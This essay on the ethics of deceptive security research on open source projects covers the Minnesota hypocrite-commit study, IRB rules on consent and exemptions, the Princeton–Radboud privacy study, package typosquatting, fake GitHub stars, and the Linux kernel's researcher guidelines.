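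The computer scientist Hugo Jonker proposes a simpler test in *Ethics in CS research*, under which a study is human subject research if it would not work without humans reacting or responding. The hypocrite-commit experiment plainly meets this condition, since without a reviewer there would be nothing to measure. But Jonker's guideline is too broad as a reading of the Common Rule, because it would also cover the email asking for a monthly count. It works better as a warning that a researcher should ask an ethics committee.

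Under the regulation's text, the maintainers who answered the flawed patches were probably human subjects, and the Minnesota board was probably wrong. The regulation does not define "about", so the opposite reading is not absurd. The IEEE S&P program committee exchanged more than 170 recorded messages and comments on the paper and still could not agree whether the study was direct human subjects research. It agreed, however, that the study had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders", a term from *The Menlo Report* for people who are not the direct subjects of research but whom it can harm.

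The classification also applies only to the live test. Wu and Lu used public records to study six years of kernel history and did not have to contact anyone, so that work falls outside the definition. The people who run Linux were not human subjects under any reading of the definition, because the researchers obtained no information about them.

### Why the test would not have been exempt

Even if the study did involve human subjects, it may have been exempt, as the phrase "exempt letter" implied. Two exempt categories seem plausible.

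One exemption covers tests, surveys, interviews and the observation of public behavior, which Syracuse University lists among its examples of exempt research. Code review on a public mailing list is public behavior, so a researcher who only read the list might qualify. But Wu and Lu sent patches to produce the behavior they wanted to observe, and the exemption does not cover that kind of intervention.

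Another category, for "benign behavioral interventions", was written for researchers who do change something and then record how adults respond.

 

The main condition, as reproduced by the University of Missouri–St. Louis, is that the subject must be an adult who "prospectively agrees to the intervention and information collection". The intervention must also be brief, harmless and painless, and the investigator must have no reason to think that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. Typical examples are playing an online game or solving puzzles under different noise conditions. Reading a five-line patch is about as brief and painless as these. It is more doubtful that a researcher could expect an expert not to mind being tricked in front of colleagues.

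Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), a study that deceives people about its nature or purposes can use this exemption only if they authorize the deception in advance. They must agree to take part in research knowing that they will be unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purposes.

A study of code review could meet the exemption's requirement that subjects agree to be deceived. Researchers could recruit maintainers for an experiment, warn them that some of what they hear about its purpose will be false, and then give them patches to review. A covert test can't meet the requirement because its subjects don't know they are in a study. Wu and Lu's design therefore ruled out the exemption from the start. They wrote in the open letter that they had not asked for permission because maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the flawed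 patches.

A covert test with human subjects needs ordinary IRB review, and it can go ahead without consent only if the board grants a waiver.

### The Princeton–Radboud privacy study

A second case suggests that the problem behind the Minnesota ruling extends beyond a late and incomplete application. In *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation*, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar (2021) described emailing websites to learn how they handled requests under the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA, two privacy laws that let people ask an organization for the data it holds on them. The researchers emailed because few websites publish their procedures for these requests.

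The researchers drew the websites from a ranking of popular sites and from public datasets of sites that track visitors. An automated system looked for an email address for each website and estimated how likely it was to be the right one. If confidence was too low, the system sent nothing. If confidence was higher, it sent a message describing the study. If confidence was highest, it sent one or several messages that imitated inquiries from real users, using domains registered for the purpose, some with French or Russian endings. The researchers wanted to know whether websites treated people differently depending on where they were from. They compared the method to "secret shopper" research, in which investigators pose as customers.

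The study page doesn't give the total number of emails sent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the study appeared to have involved "masses of emails". Recipients included open source projects. On December 14, 2021, Princeton University (2021) sent the honest version of the email to the public mailing list of notmuch, an open source email program, with the university's name in the subject line.

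The messages from invented users alarmed people. One message, quoted in *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too*, ended by requiring a reply within 45 days and citing the California Civil Code. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reported that the recipients included nonprofits and bloggers, and that some feared litigation or regulatory attention. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) said many businesses would have to pay outside counsel to work out an answer. The lawyer accepted that secret-shopper research has value, but objected that these recipients had "no idea they're taking part in a study".

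Princeton's IRB had ruled that the study was not human subjects research. Teixeira and colleagues said they had sent the board an application detailing their methods. They gave two reasons for the board's conclusion: the study focused on the policies and practices of websites, and the emails did not ask for personally identifiable information. Wu and Lu made almost exactly the same arguments. The point about personal information again addresses only one of the definition's two alternatives.

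The argument about policies is stronger here than it was in Minnesota. A large company's procedure for privacy requests should be the same whichever employee describes it, so the answer is about the company. In the kernel test, the result depended on who reviewed the patch and how closely they read it. But the argument is weaker for smaller websites. A volunteer who runs a social media site alone may have had no policy until the email arrived, so the reply records what that volunteer decided to do. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* makes a related complaint that the researchers refer throughout to "websites" that respond or decline to respond, even though people had to read the messages. The board's ruling was reasonable for the companies in the sample but doubtful for the one-person sites.

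The researchers stopped sending emails on December 15. Three days later Jonathan Mayer, the principal investigator, apologized and took responsibility, writing that he was dismayed the messages had come across as security risks or legal threats. The team then wrote to recipients to identify the study and tell them to disregard the earlier email. It deleted all the responses on December 31. Mayer promised to write up the episode as a case study in research ethics. Mishcon de Reya suggested that the study might also have made it harder for real people to exercise their rights under the two laws.

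### How British and European reviewers would classify the work

The words "about whom" matter less outside the United States. Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule for research in general. Universities and funders set their own policies, which usually cover research with "human participants" and commonly treat deception or a lack of consent as a reason for fuller review. A maintainer who answers a researcher's email participates in the study in the ordinary sense, even if the researcher is interested only in the project. A British committee would therefore probably classify both studies as research with human participants.

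Data protection law would also undercut the claim that the kernel study collected no personal data. The GDPR and Britain's version of it count any information relating to an identifiable living person as personal data, even if it is already public. A European team that saved a named maintainer's reply would be handling personal data.

Dutch practice supports the same conclusion, with some reservations. The ethics board for social and behavioral sciences at Utrecht University rejects proposals that place a disproportionate burden on participants, lack proper informed consent, or do not comply with the GDPR. A covert test of maintainers would have difficulty meeting at least the consent requirement. But computer scientists do not usually answer to a social science board, and Jonker warns of a "trap" in which an ethics committee sees no privacy violation and concludes that there is no problem.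 He advises researchers to explain what else is at stake. The privacy study's team included Gunes Acar of Radboud University in the Netherlands, but the study page's account of its ethics review mentions only Princeton's board.

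## Can deception without consent be justified?

If the Minnesota board had classed the kernel study as human research, it would have had to decide whether Wu and Lu could deceive maintainers who had not agreed to take part. There is a case for allowing this, since US rules allow some research without consent and there are good reasons to want realistic tests of code review.

### The case for testing without warning

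A maintainer who expects a planted flaw will probably read the next few patches more carefully than usual. An announced test therefore measures how well people review code when they are on guard, whereas a real attack would come without warning.

Old records can't fully replace a live test either. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) said they had collected 138 earlier patches that introduced bugs. Somebody had eventually found every one of those bugs. Any such collection leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed, so it gives no reliable figure for how many bad patches get through. A researcher who plants a flaw knows it is there and can count how often reviewers miss it.

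The threat is also real. On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported on a security mailing list that recent releases of xz, a data-compression tool that most Linux systems include, contained a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker). Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Freund found the backdoor because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. If so, researchers have a good reason to study how well manual review works.

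Wu and Lu could also cite a precedent. In 2013 Lu and other researchers showed that malicious apps could pass Apple's app review. Wu and Lu said that Apple soon hardened its system as a result, and they argued that users of open source software have a right to know about such risks too.

The xz attack offers less support than it might seem for testing whether maintainers spot a small bad patch from an unknown Gmail address. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, earned trust through ordinary, useful work while other accounts pressed an overstretched volunteer to share control of the project. The attacker then hid harmful code in test files and release archives, where a reviewer reading patches was unlikely to see it. Testing with a stranger's patch would have revealed little about maintainers' defenses against that attack. A faithful test would require years of false friendship with a tired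 volunteer, which an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve.

### The case against

Studies that submit deceptive patches use maintainers' work for a purpose they did not agree to. Wu and Lu admitted that their study had wasted maintainers' "precious time" and said they could not think of a better solution. Maintainers review bad patches all the time, so a few more add little to their hours. But reviewing a beginner's bad patch may gain the project a contributor, while reviewing a planted one brings it nothing unless the researcher later explains what the reviewer missed.

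The damage to trust is harder to measure. Win, Wang and Tan (2023), in *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects*, wrote that the kernel incident revealed an attack on the basic premise of open source, which is that anyone can contribute. They also examined 316 GitHub discussions in which people had complained of unethical behavior. Eight concerned contributors who had promoted their own software without mentioning that it was theirs. The software may have been perfectly good, but people objected to the hidden motive. A researcher posing as an ordinary contributor hides a motive too, and if maintainers respond by trusting strangers less, newcomers with honest patches will pay for it. (Win and colleagues themselves only read existing discussions, because they did not want to spam developers with a survey.)

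The people who run the software could lose the most. They have no part in the exchange between researcher and maintainer, and most would never learn that a test had put them at risk.

The kernel study offered little new knowledge to justify its deception. In the same FAQ, Wu and Lu called bug-introducing patches "a known problem in the Linux community" and said that several earlier papers had shown it. They meant this as reassurance that they had not caught anyone unawares, but it undercuts their main justification. Nobody knew how often reviewers miss a planted flaw, and three patches could not establish that. A similar study small enough to be nearly harmless would teach very little, while one large enough to estimate the rate would take far more of people's time and put many more flaws in circulation.

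The Apple precedent is not very close either. Apple pays its reviewers and could redesign its system once it knew of the weakness. Wu and Lu advised kernel developers to use better tools and recruit more people, but an understaffed project presumably wanted to do both already.

### Would a board have waived consent?

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an IRB can waive consent only if it finds, and documents, that a study meets five conditions.

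The research must involve no more than minimal risk to the subjects. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine tests. Kernel maintainers already read bad code and argue about it every day. The main added risk was embarrassment, since the emails were public and a determined reader might have worked out who had missed a flaw. A review board could reasonably have considered that risk minimal.

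The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. The kernel study met this condition almost by definition if "the research" means a covert test of unprepared reviewers. But if it means an inquiry into whether small patches can hide serious flaws, Wu and Lu could have answered much of it from past patches, or with reviewers who had agreed to take part. This second, broader reading seems better, because otherwise any researcher could meet the condition by making secrecy part of the design.

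A study may use identifiable private information without consent only if the research could not be done without that information in identifiable form. Kernel mailing lists are public, so this condition probably did not apply. If a board had disagreed, Wu and Lu could easily have recorded whether a reviewer approved each patch without recording who the reviewer was.

The waiver also must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. "Rights" here can't include the right to give consent, or no board could ever waive it. But kernel developers complained that the researchers had contributed under false names, which their rules forbid, and so had removed a protection that the maintainers had set up for themselves. The effect on welfare was a few lost hours at most. Boards might well disagree about whether the study met this condition.

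Finally, subjects must receive additional pertinent information afterwards "whenever appropriate". The kernel study fails this requirement, and would have failed it even if Wu and Lu had followed their plan exactly. They planned to tell maintainers who approved a patch that it was bad, but not that there was a study. Maintainers who rejected a patch would have heard nothing.

A board with a full description of the study should therefore have refused the waiver, if only because there was no plan to debrief anyone. An honest letter to each maintainer afterwards would easily fix that defect and make the case for a waiver arguable. That is uncomfortable, because none of the five conditions mentions the people who would run the flawed code. The minimal-risk condition covers only risk "to the subjects", so a vulnerability that reached millions of devices would count only to the extent that it harmed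 the maintainers.

### A hypothetical estimate of costs and benefits

Weighing the interests of users as well requires estimating what could go wrong, but security researchers seldom publish such estimates. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and found a lack of discussion of balancing harms and benefits.

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented. Researchers send 60 flawed patches to open source projects. Two reviewers spend half an hour each on every patch, which takes 60 hours in total. The researchers intend to stop every patch before release, but each has a 1-in-200 chance of slipping through, so the expected number of escaped flaws is 0.3. Each escaped flaw exposes a million users, and one in 10,000 of them loses ten hours recovering from an attack. That makes 1,000 hours of harm per escaped flaw, or 300 expected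 hours for the study.

On the other side, suppose the findings improve code review enough to give an even chance of stopping one similar flaw in future. This saves an expected 500 hours, and the study comes out 140 hours ahead. As a formula:

net benefit = D × (b − N × p) − N × R × T

D is the harm from one escaped flaw, b the expected number of future flaws prevented, N the number of patches, p the chance that a patch escapes, R the number of reviewers per patch, and T the time each reviewer spends. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives all results in hours.

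| Assumption changed | Reviewers' time | Expected harm to users | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 300 | 500 | +140 |
| Each review takes an hour | 120 | 300 | 500 | +80 |
| Each flaw exposes 10 million users | 60 | 3,000 | 5,000 | +1,940 |
| Chance of escape is 1 in 2,000 | 60 | 30 | 500 | +410 |
| Chance of escape is 1 in 100 | 60 | 600 | 500 | −160 |
| Findings prevent no future flaws | 60 | 300 | 0 | −360 |

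The result depends mainly on whether the study prevents more flaws than it lets out. With the other numbers unchanged, it breaks even when the chance of escape is about 1 in 136. Reviewers' time makes little difference, despite its prominence in the complaints. The number of users doesn't usually decide whether the study is worthwhile either, because more users raise both the harm and the benefit. With fewer than about 300,000 users, however, the reviewers' time does tip the result into a loss.

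No researcher could estimate that chance so precisely in advance, but researchers can reduce it by watching each patch and withdrawing it at once. Estimating the benefit is a bigger problem, because the person doing it is usually the one who wants to run the study.

The kernel study does badly on both benefit and the risk of a patch escaping the experiment. Its benefit was probably small because the weakness was already known. The researchers' safeguard against escape failed with the cryptography patch, although that patch still had to go through weeks of testing before reaching users.

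The estimate also leaves out what happens if people find out about the deception and get angry. A review like the one that followed the kernel study, at an estimated 109 hours, would use up most of the 140-hour gain in the example.

### Where two ethical frameworks disagree

Adding volunteers' hours to users' hours and comparing totals is already a moral choice. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) contrast this consequentialist approach, which judges an action by its results, with deontological ethics, which reasons from duties and rights and considers what each person is owed. The consequentialists they discuss are utilitarians, who choose whatever produces the greatest net well-being. Their version of deontological ethics is based on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people purely as means. To sharpen the contrast, they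 treat duties as absolute, which many philosophers would not.

In one scenario, hackers steal and publish the records of a company that matches people with jobs. Many suspect the company's software of racial and gender bias. The applicants want every copy of the data deleted, but a research group has one and wants to use it to check for bias. A utilitarian would allow this, because many future applicants could benefit and the leak has already happened. A Kantian would object, because the researchers would be using people's private records against their express wishes to help others.

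Kohno and colleagues mention the kernel study only briefly, noting that both the open source and research communities judged it unethical, but their reasoning also applies to it. A utilitarian who accepted the numbers in the hypothetical would approve the study for its 140-hour gain. A Kantian would object regardless of the gain, and even if the risk to users were reduced, because the researchers use maintainers as instruments and give them no chance to refuse.

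In another scenario from Kohno and colleagues, a conference reviewer learns from a confidential paper that their employer's product has a serious flaw, and considers telling the employer. Kohno and colleagues argue on Kantian grounds that breaking promises of confidentiality could not become a general rule, because peer review would then be impossible. Code review similarly depends on contributors mostly meaning what they say. If researchers could lie to maintainers whenever it was useful, maintainers would have good reason to stop accepting patches from strangers, and researchers would then have no reviews of such patches to study.

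Consequentialists can also disagree among themselves. Kohno and colleagues distinguish those who judge an action by its actual results from those who judge it by its likely results. Sending the cryptography patch did no harm in the end, because the patch turned out to be valid, but it looks much worse when judged by its likely result, because Wu and Lu had meant the patch to be flawed. Likely results seem the better standard for research, because an ethics board has to decide before the results are known.

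A rule utilitarian, who looks for the general rule with the best overall results, would also count the trust lost if many groups ran tests like this. An estimate for a single study leaves out most of that loss. A rule utilitarian could therefore reach a verdict close to the Kantian one, but for different reasons.

The two frameworks probably agree about the kernel study, which offered little benefit, carried some risk to users, and had nobody's consent. They disagree about a better study, with a large sample, reliable safeguards and an honest debriefing. A utilitarian could approve that study, while a Kantian would still insist that maintainers agree in advance. Kohno and colleagues do not say which framework is right, but they warn researchers against deciding what they want to do and then finding a framework that permits it. They recommend publishing the reasoning under more than one framework.

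### Conditions for deception, and the legal risk

Xiao and colleagues take a position between the two. They think deception in security research can be justified if researchers use the least deceptive means that would work, the study is valuable enough to warrant the deception, and bystanders suffer little or no harm, violation of rights or injustice.

The condition on bystanders is a limit that benefits cannot outweigh. Xiao and colleagues hold that no deception would be justified if it led to significant harm to users. The hypothetical study would probably fail this condition, even though its net benefit is 140 hours, because it carries a sizable chance of real attacks on users. It might pass if the chance of escape were 1 in 2,000.

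The kernel study meets these conditions poorly. Less deceptive designs were available, such as a controlled experiment with volunteers, which Xiao and colleagues prefer where feasible. The live test had little value, and its safeguard for users was unreliable. However, their conditions address the burden on the deceived people only indirectly, through the requirements about means and value. A valuable study could arguably satisfy every condition and still take a hundred hours of volunteer maintainers' time.

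An ethical study may still be legally risky. Xiao and colleagues, whose analysis covers only US law, write that many academics ignore this risk or assume that an IRB has dealt with it. The broadest federal offense they discuss is wire fraud. A prosecutor must prove a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would have cost someone money or property if it had succeeded. Making no profit isn't enough to protect researchers, because courts have treated confidential business information as property.

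By that standard, deceiving an open source maintainer seems less legally risky than deceiving a company. The code and the discussion are usually public, so the researcher obtains no secrets. A volunteer's lost time probably doesn't count as property either, since the Supreme Court has tied the offense to traditional property interests. Civil fraud may fit better, because those claims often depend on whether someone was harmed by relying on a false statement, as a maintainer who works on a fake patch arguably is.

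Courts have sometimes protected people who deceive to expose wrongdoing. In *Desnick v. ABC*, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover journalists, partly because their only scheme was to expose bad practices. Xiao and colleagues caution that courts have not been consistent in such cases. They add that a tenured professor can take on more legal risk than a graduate student whose visa might be at stake.

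They advise researchers to deceive no more than the study requires, avoid obtaining anything of value, and ask for permission where feasible. Permission from the target removes most of the legal risk. It can be indirect, as when a company runs a "bug bounty", an open offer to pay people who find flaws in its systems within stated limits.

### Two studies of package names

Two well-known experiments show how much permission matters. Both involved packages, ready-made software that developers install by name from public registries. Anyone can upload a package, but that doesn't mean the registries' operators or users have agreed to an experiment.

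For his bachelor's thesis, *Typosquatting in Programming Language Package Managers* (2016), Nikolai Tschacher uploaded more than 200 packages with names similar to those of popular ones. Developers who mistyped a name ran his code instead. The code sent a report to a university server, then displayed a warning that they had probably installed the wrong package. About 17,000 computers ran it, many with full administrative rights.

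This was much stronger evidence than three patches could provide, and the warning immediately gave people at least a partial explanation. But the owners of those computers had been trying to install something else and had not agreed to run Tschacher's code. A mistake in it could have damaged thousands of machines. A utilitarian might think the result was worth that risk, since he had found a way into those machines that a criminal could have used just as easily. On a rights-based view, the owners' lack of consent counts against the study however harmless the code was.

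In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), the security researcher Alex Birsan described a related trick. Many companies use private packages that exist only on their own systems. Birsan learned the names of some private packages and uploaded public ones with the same names and higher version numbers, which some companies' tools then fetched automatically. His code reached the systems of more than 35 organizations, including Apple and Microsoft, and sent back just enough information to identify them.

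Birsan wrote that every organization he targeted had given permission for security testing, through a public bug bounty or a private agreement. The employees whose machines ran the code presumably knew nothing, as in a covert penetration test, but somebody with authority over the systems had accepted the risk. Birsan also deceived mainly software, which Xiao and colleagues consider less troubling than deceiving people directly. But a company's permission covers only its own systems, not the registries that hosted the packages or an outsider who happened to install one.

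The kernel study had no equivalent permission. Linux developers invite patches from everyone, but they invite them as contributions, and no kernel bounty covered attempts to fool reviewers.

### Inflating stars and downloads

More recent research avoided most of the kernel study's harms but did not solve the problem of consent. For *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) ran two field experiments in 2023 to test whether attackers could get developers to adopt software by making it look popular.

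The first used GitHub stars, which work much like "likes". Shen and Sood found 622 new packages for the programming language Python whose code was public on GitHub, and picked 100 at random. They asked people in their network to star all 100, and also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them. By the end, the median package starred only by the network had gained 19 more stars than the untouched packages, and the median package that also got bought stars had gained 69 more. Shen and Sood detected no difference in downloads a month later, or at four later checks.

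In the second experiment, the researchers randomly selected 4,814 of 23,916 Python packages and used a script to download each one 100 times. The higher counts did not lead to more downloads by other people.

Shen and Sood defend the design mainly on consequentialist grounds. Fake popularity is a documented method of attack, and they argue that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic and that the harms were small and brief. They collected no sensitive data, changed no code and exposed nobody to malicious software. They also acknowledge that the maintainers had not consented and that finding no effect does not remove this concern. Their defense is franker than that of Wu and Lu, who denied that they were studying people.

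A utilitarian would probably approve of Shen and Sood's study, because nobody had to review anything and no flaw entered anyone's software. But the study's benefits were also limited. Shen and Sood kept the manipulation modest for ethical reasons, so they can't rule out that a larger campaign would work. The kernel researchers faced the same difficulty, since the precautions they took to protect people also limited what they could learn, and that knowledge was supposed to justify the deception.

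Some of the harms are also easy to overlook. Within about a week of the study's start, owners had deleted or made private 37 of the 522 untouched projects, compared with three of the 100 that received stars. Shen and Sood suggest that the extra stars may have encouraged owners to keep their projects up, though the difference could easily be chance. If they are right, fake praise affected what people did with their own work, and those people had no way of knowing it was fake.

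Buying stars raises another problem. Shen and Sood cite research finding that most fake stars on GitHub promote disguised malware, yet they bought 1,250 from a vendor in that market. They also recommend that GitHub freeze or flag projects that engage in coordinated manipulation. But they gave bought stars to 25 maintainers without telling them, and GitHub would have had trouble distinguishing these maintainers from cheats. Shen and Sood describe any effect on the projects' reputations as small and temporary, but that depended on GitHub not penalizing the projects for the fake stars. For future studies, they suggest registries of maintainers who agree in advance to take part in experiments.

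## Who can give permission for a project, and which designs avoid deceiving the unwitting?

The registries that Shen and Sood suggest would let each maintainer decide whether to take part in experiments. A researcher could instead seek project-level permission, in which a few of the project's leaders agree to a study in advance and the reviewers do not know about it. A trusted insider holds a list of the test patches and stops any that reviewers accept. This design is the closest open source equivalent of a covert penetration test.

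### What a leader's permission would change

The people who run the software benefit most from project-level permission. The cryptography maintainer applied a test patch before Wu and Lu could object. An insider who knew about the study and was watching his copy of the kernel could have told him to remove the patch the same day. An insider who waited for the merge window would have protected ordinary users but not the people who test linux-next.

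Leaders can also set limits, as the customer does in a penetration test. They might allow ten patches, and none in code that handles encryption. Because leaders can also refuse, a study that depends on their agreement will cover only projects whose leaders were willing to have their review process tested, and those projects may well be better than average at reviewing patches.

Permission changes much less for the reviewers. They still spend time on fake patches, and someone they work with is now helping to deceive them. If they find out and resent it, the project may suffer more than it would from a quarrel with a university.

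### Can a leader consent for volunteers?

Readers of LWN argued about permission in May 2021. One wrote that their workplace regularly sent fake phishing messages to see who clicked, without asking individual employees, and that this was annoying but hardly comparable to secretly giving people drugs. Another replied that somebody senior would have approved those messages, and that employees had probably accepted terms of use when they took the job. Nobody senior in the kernel project had approved the study, and its developers had not accepted any such terms.

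As noted in the reply, an employer owns the systems under test and pays for the time the test takes, but an open source leader does not. Torvalds can reasonably accept a risk to the kernel's code, but a leader who agrees to a covert test also commits other people's free time to it.

A project leader's agreement does not count as a reviewer's informed consent under US rules. If the reviewers are human subjects, an IRB would still have to waive their consent. The leader's support might make a waiver easier to justify, since someone who knows the project would have judged the risk acceptable and could help debrief the reviewers afterwards.

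Developers seem to give project leaders some say. Feitelson (2021), in *We do not appreciate being experimented on*, surveyed 168 open source developers and 56 researchers about the ethics of experiments on open source projects. Many would agree to these experiments if the subjects were notified and gave informed consent, and in special cases if only the project's leaders agreed. About 9% of the developers he contacted responded, and he warns that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, so the survey supports leader-only permission as an exception at most.

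The practical argument for relying on leaders is that large projects have too many people to ask. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007) points out that a project may have thousands of contributors, and that a researcher cannot know in advance whose work a study will examine. But a test of code review involves far fewer people. Only a handful of reviewers saw each of Wu and Lu's patches, and the kernel's documentation lists which maintainers to contact, so it would have been easy to ask them, though asking would have put them on guard.

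Permission from a leader can also serve the more modest purpose of letting researchers invite a project's members to take part. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that recruiting after the kernel study required "extreme caution". Researchers often collect developers' addresses from public code, but this team instead asked contacts at companies and open source projects for permission to share a survey. Those who responded then consented individually.

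Some projects have no leader who can give permission. Even in the Linux kernel, one LWN reader objected that Kroah-Hartman had presumed to speak for all maintainers when he announced the ban on University of Minnesota contributions. If several maintainers have equal authority, a researcher could ask all of them, but then few unwarned reviewers may be left. If a project has only one maintainer, asking permission warns the person being tested, so a covert study with permission is impossible. The person asked may also be an attacker. In early 2024, a researcher who asked the xz maintainers for permission to test the project's defenses could have been asking Jia Tan, who planted a backdoor in it.

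### Consent from a leader, with a public notice

A gentler study shows how leader consent works when nobody hides it from the rest of the project. In *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software*, Yehudi, Goble and Jay (2023) examined whether common measures of a project's health predict its survival. They followed 38 projects for about a year through surveys and public GitHub records. The largest had more than 1,200 contributors over its history, so getting consent from each one wasn't feasible.

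The researchers got consent from one leader of each project, put a notice about the study on the project's repository, and reported GitHub activity by project rather than by individual. The leaders were supposed to add the notice to the readme, the page visitors see first. Many did not, so the researchers sent those projects a pull request adding it before collecting any GitHub data. Some projects wanted the notice elsewhere, and the researchers settled for a post in the issue tracker and an email to the mailing list.

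Many projects accepted the notice without comment. One respondent thought the researchers were "a bit overcautious", since the project was already open. In some projects, though, other maintainers strongly opposed the notice, and Yehudi and colleagues had to appeal to the leader who had signed up. They do not report how many disputes there were, because they had not expected any. Some maintainers objected even though a leader had agreed and the study only read public data. They were able to object because they knew about the study.

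A public notice works well for observational studies but is harder to use in tests of reviewers' vigilance. Reviewers who are told about planted flaws will look for them, but describing the study only as "research on code review" withholds what they would most want to know.

### The Linux kernel's rules for researchers

The kernel developers have adopted a stricter standard than requiring a project leader's consent. In its report on the Minnesota affair, their advisory board had promised guidance for researchers, and Cook (2022), in *[PATCH v3] Documentation/process*, posted the text that became official that March. Kroah-Hartman helped write it, and Wenwen Wang, the former member of Lu's group whose own patches had come under suspicion, reviewed it with others.

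The Linux kernel community welcomes research on the kernel, but its *Researcher Guidelines* set different rules for studying what developers have produced and for experimenting on developers. Anyone may study public code, commits and mailing-list posts without permission, provided they follow ordinary research ethics. Research on developers' behavior that involves interacting with them requires "the explicit agreement of, and full disclosure to, the individual developers involved".

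The guidelines count sending a patch as interacting with a developer. They say developers have consented to good-faith contributions, but not to deliberately flawed patches or misleading comments in discussions. This addresses a defense that a researcher might make of hypocrite commits, that a project open to everyone's patches has already agreed to receive bad ones. The guidelines object to such deception for reasons that include the drain on developers' time and morale, the loss of trust in the contributor's whole organization, and the risk to users.

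Researchers who send genuine fixes must explain them in some detail. The description of a patch should cover:

- the problem, how it could arise on a running system, and what effect it would have
- how the researcher found it, including any tools, and in which version of Linux
- what the patch changes, why the change is correct, and how the researcher tested it
- which earlier change it corrects, and who else has reviewed it

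First-time contributors should also have someone check a patch privately before they post it. This check is compulsory for anyone developers have told to review their patches more carefully, as they told the University of Minnesota. If the rules had existed in April 2021, Pakki would have had to disclose that a new tool had found the bugs he was trying to fix, which might have prevented much of the suspicion. The Linux kernel's documentation on tool-generated content cites this disclosure rule as existing practice.

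The rules on consent and patches have not changed since 2022. The main addition is a section discouraging surveys, proposed in August 2023 by Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*. It describes a survey as a one-way demand on busy people and suggests that researchers come to developer events instead. Contributors seem to read the guidelines. In a mailing-list thread from May and June 2026, one maintainer observed that people had begun copying the sample patch description exactly, and asked whether notes about limited testing belonged in the kernel's permanent history. Cook replied that other maintainers wanted that information.

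Project-level permission does not satisfy these rules, because the individual developers have to agree. Torvalds could presumably make an exception, but the text doesn't provide for one. The Linux kernel community overstates the case when it calls its consent rule "standard research ethics", because US review boards can waive consent. The requirement of "full disclosure" is stricter still and, read literally, would forbid an experiment in which developers agree to review some code but learn only afterwards that the researchers were interested in security.

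Feitelson recommended that repositories and projects set out rules for research, but policies as specific as the kernel's are hard to find. *Beyond the repo*, a set of best practices for researchers, warns against treating critical open source systems as test beds "without consent of the community", but "the community" could mean its leaders, a majority of its members or everyone.

### Could a project opt in through a standing policy?

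A project could also have a written policy that invites tests, as a bug bounty does for software. Nobody would have to negotiate each test, and researchers who followed the rules would know their tests were welcome.

The comparison is limited because a bounty invites people to attack code, whereas a policy on deceptive patches would invite them to deceive the people who review it. Bounties also take up reviewers' time. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) studied how open source projects handle bounty reports in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...* They found that, for maintainers who had used one bounty platform, the greatest difficulties included pressure to review reports and bounty hunters who cared more about money or credit than about security. An open invitation to send fake patches could easily produce the same problems.

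A workable policy would therefore have to be narrower than a bounty. It could cap the number of test patches per year, allow only studies that an ethics board had reviewed, and require researchers to register every patch with the insider before sending it. Without registration, an attacker whose backdoor was discovered could claim to have been doing research.

A policy also brings back the problem of who consents. Newcomers could read it before joining, but a majority might commit existing maintainers who had not agreed to it. Those maintainers could leave, but that is a lot to ask of somebody who has spent years on a project. In *Should I Get Involved?*, Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra (2022) ask, as earlier work on internet research did, whether every member of a community must consent or "a few individuals represent the group", but they leave the question open. For deceptive patches, a project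 could avoid the problem by letting each reviewer join or decline privately and sending test patches only to those who had joined.

### Experiments with reviewers who have agreed

Researchers can learn a lot about how reviewers miss security flaws without involving a live project. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers, most of them professionals, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers wrote the code for the experiment and planted two security flaws in it. One flaw was that the code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. The other was that it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break.

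Participants consented to a study of code review, but the recruiting material did not reveal its actual aim. The researchers gave 33 participants no special instructions and asked 41 others to focus on security. Two more groups also received checklists, which made no significant further difference.

| Instructions | Found the password leak | Found the weak encryption method |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond reviewing the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
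| Concentrate on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

These results partly support Wu and Lu's worry about warning people. A single instruction to think about security had a very large effect, so an announced test for planted flaws would probably make reviewers look far better than they are. But the 33 reviewers who didn't get that instruction had also consented, knowing they were in a study but not what it was for. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the distortion by recruiting willing participants without telling them the study's full purpose. After each review, the researchers showed participants both flaws and explained them, which gave reviewers something in return for their time.

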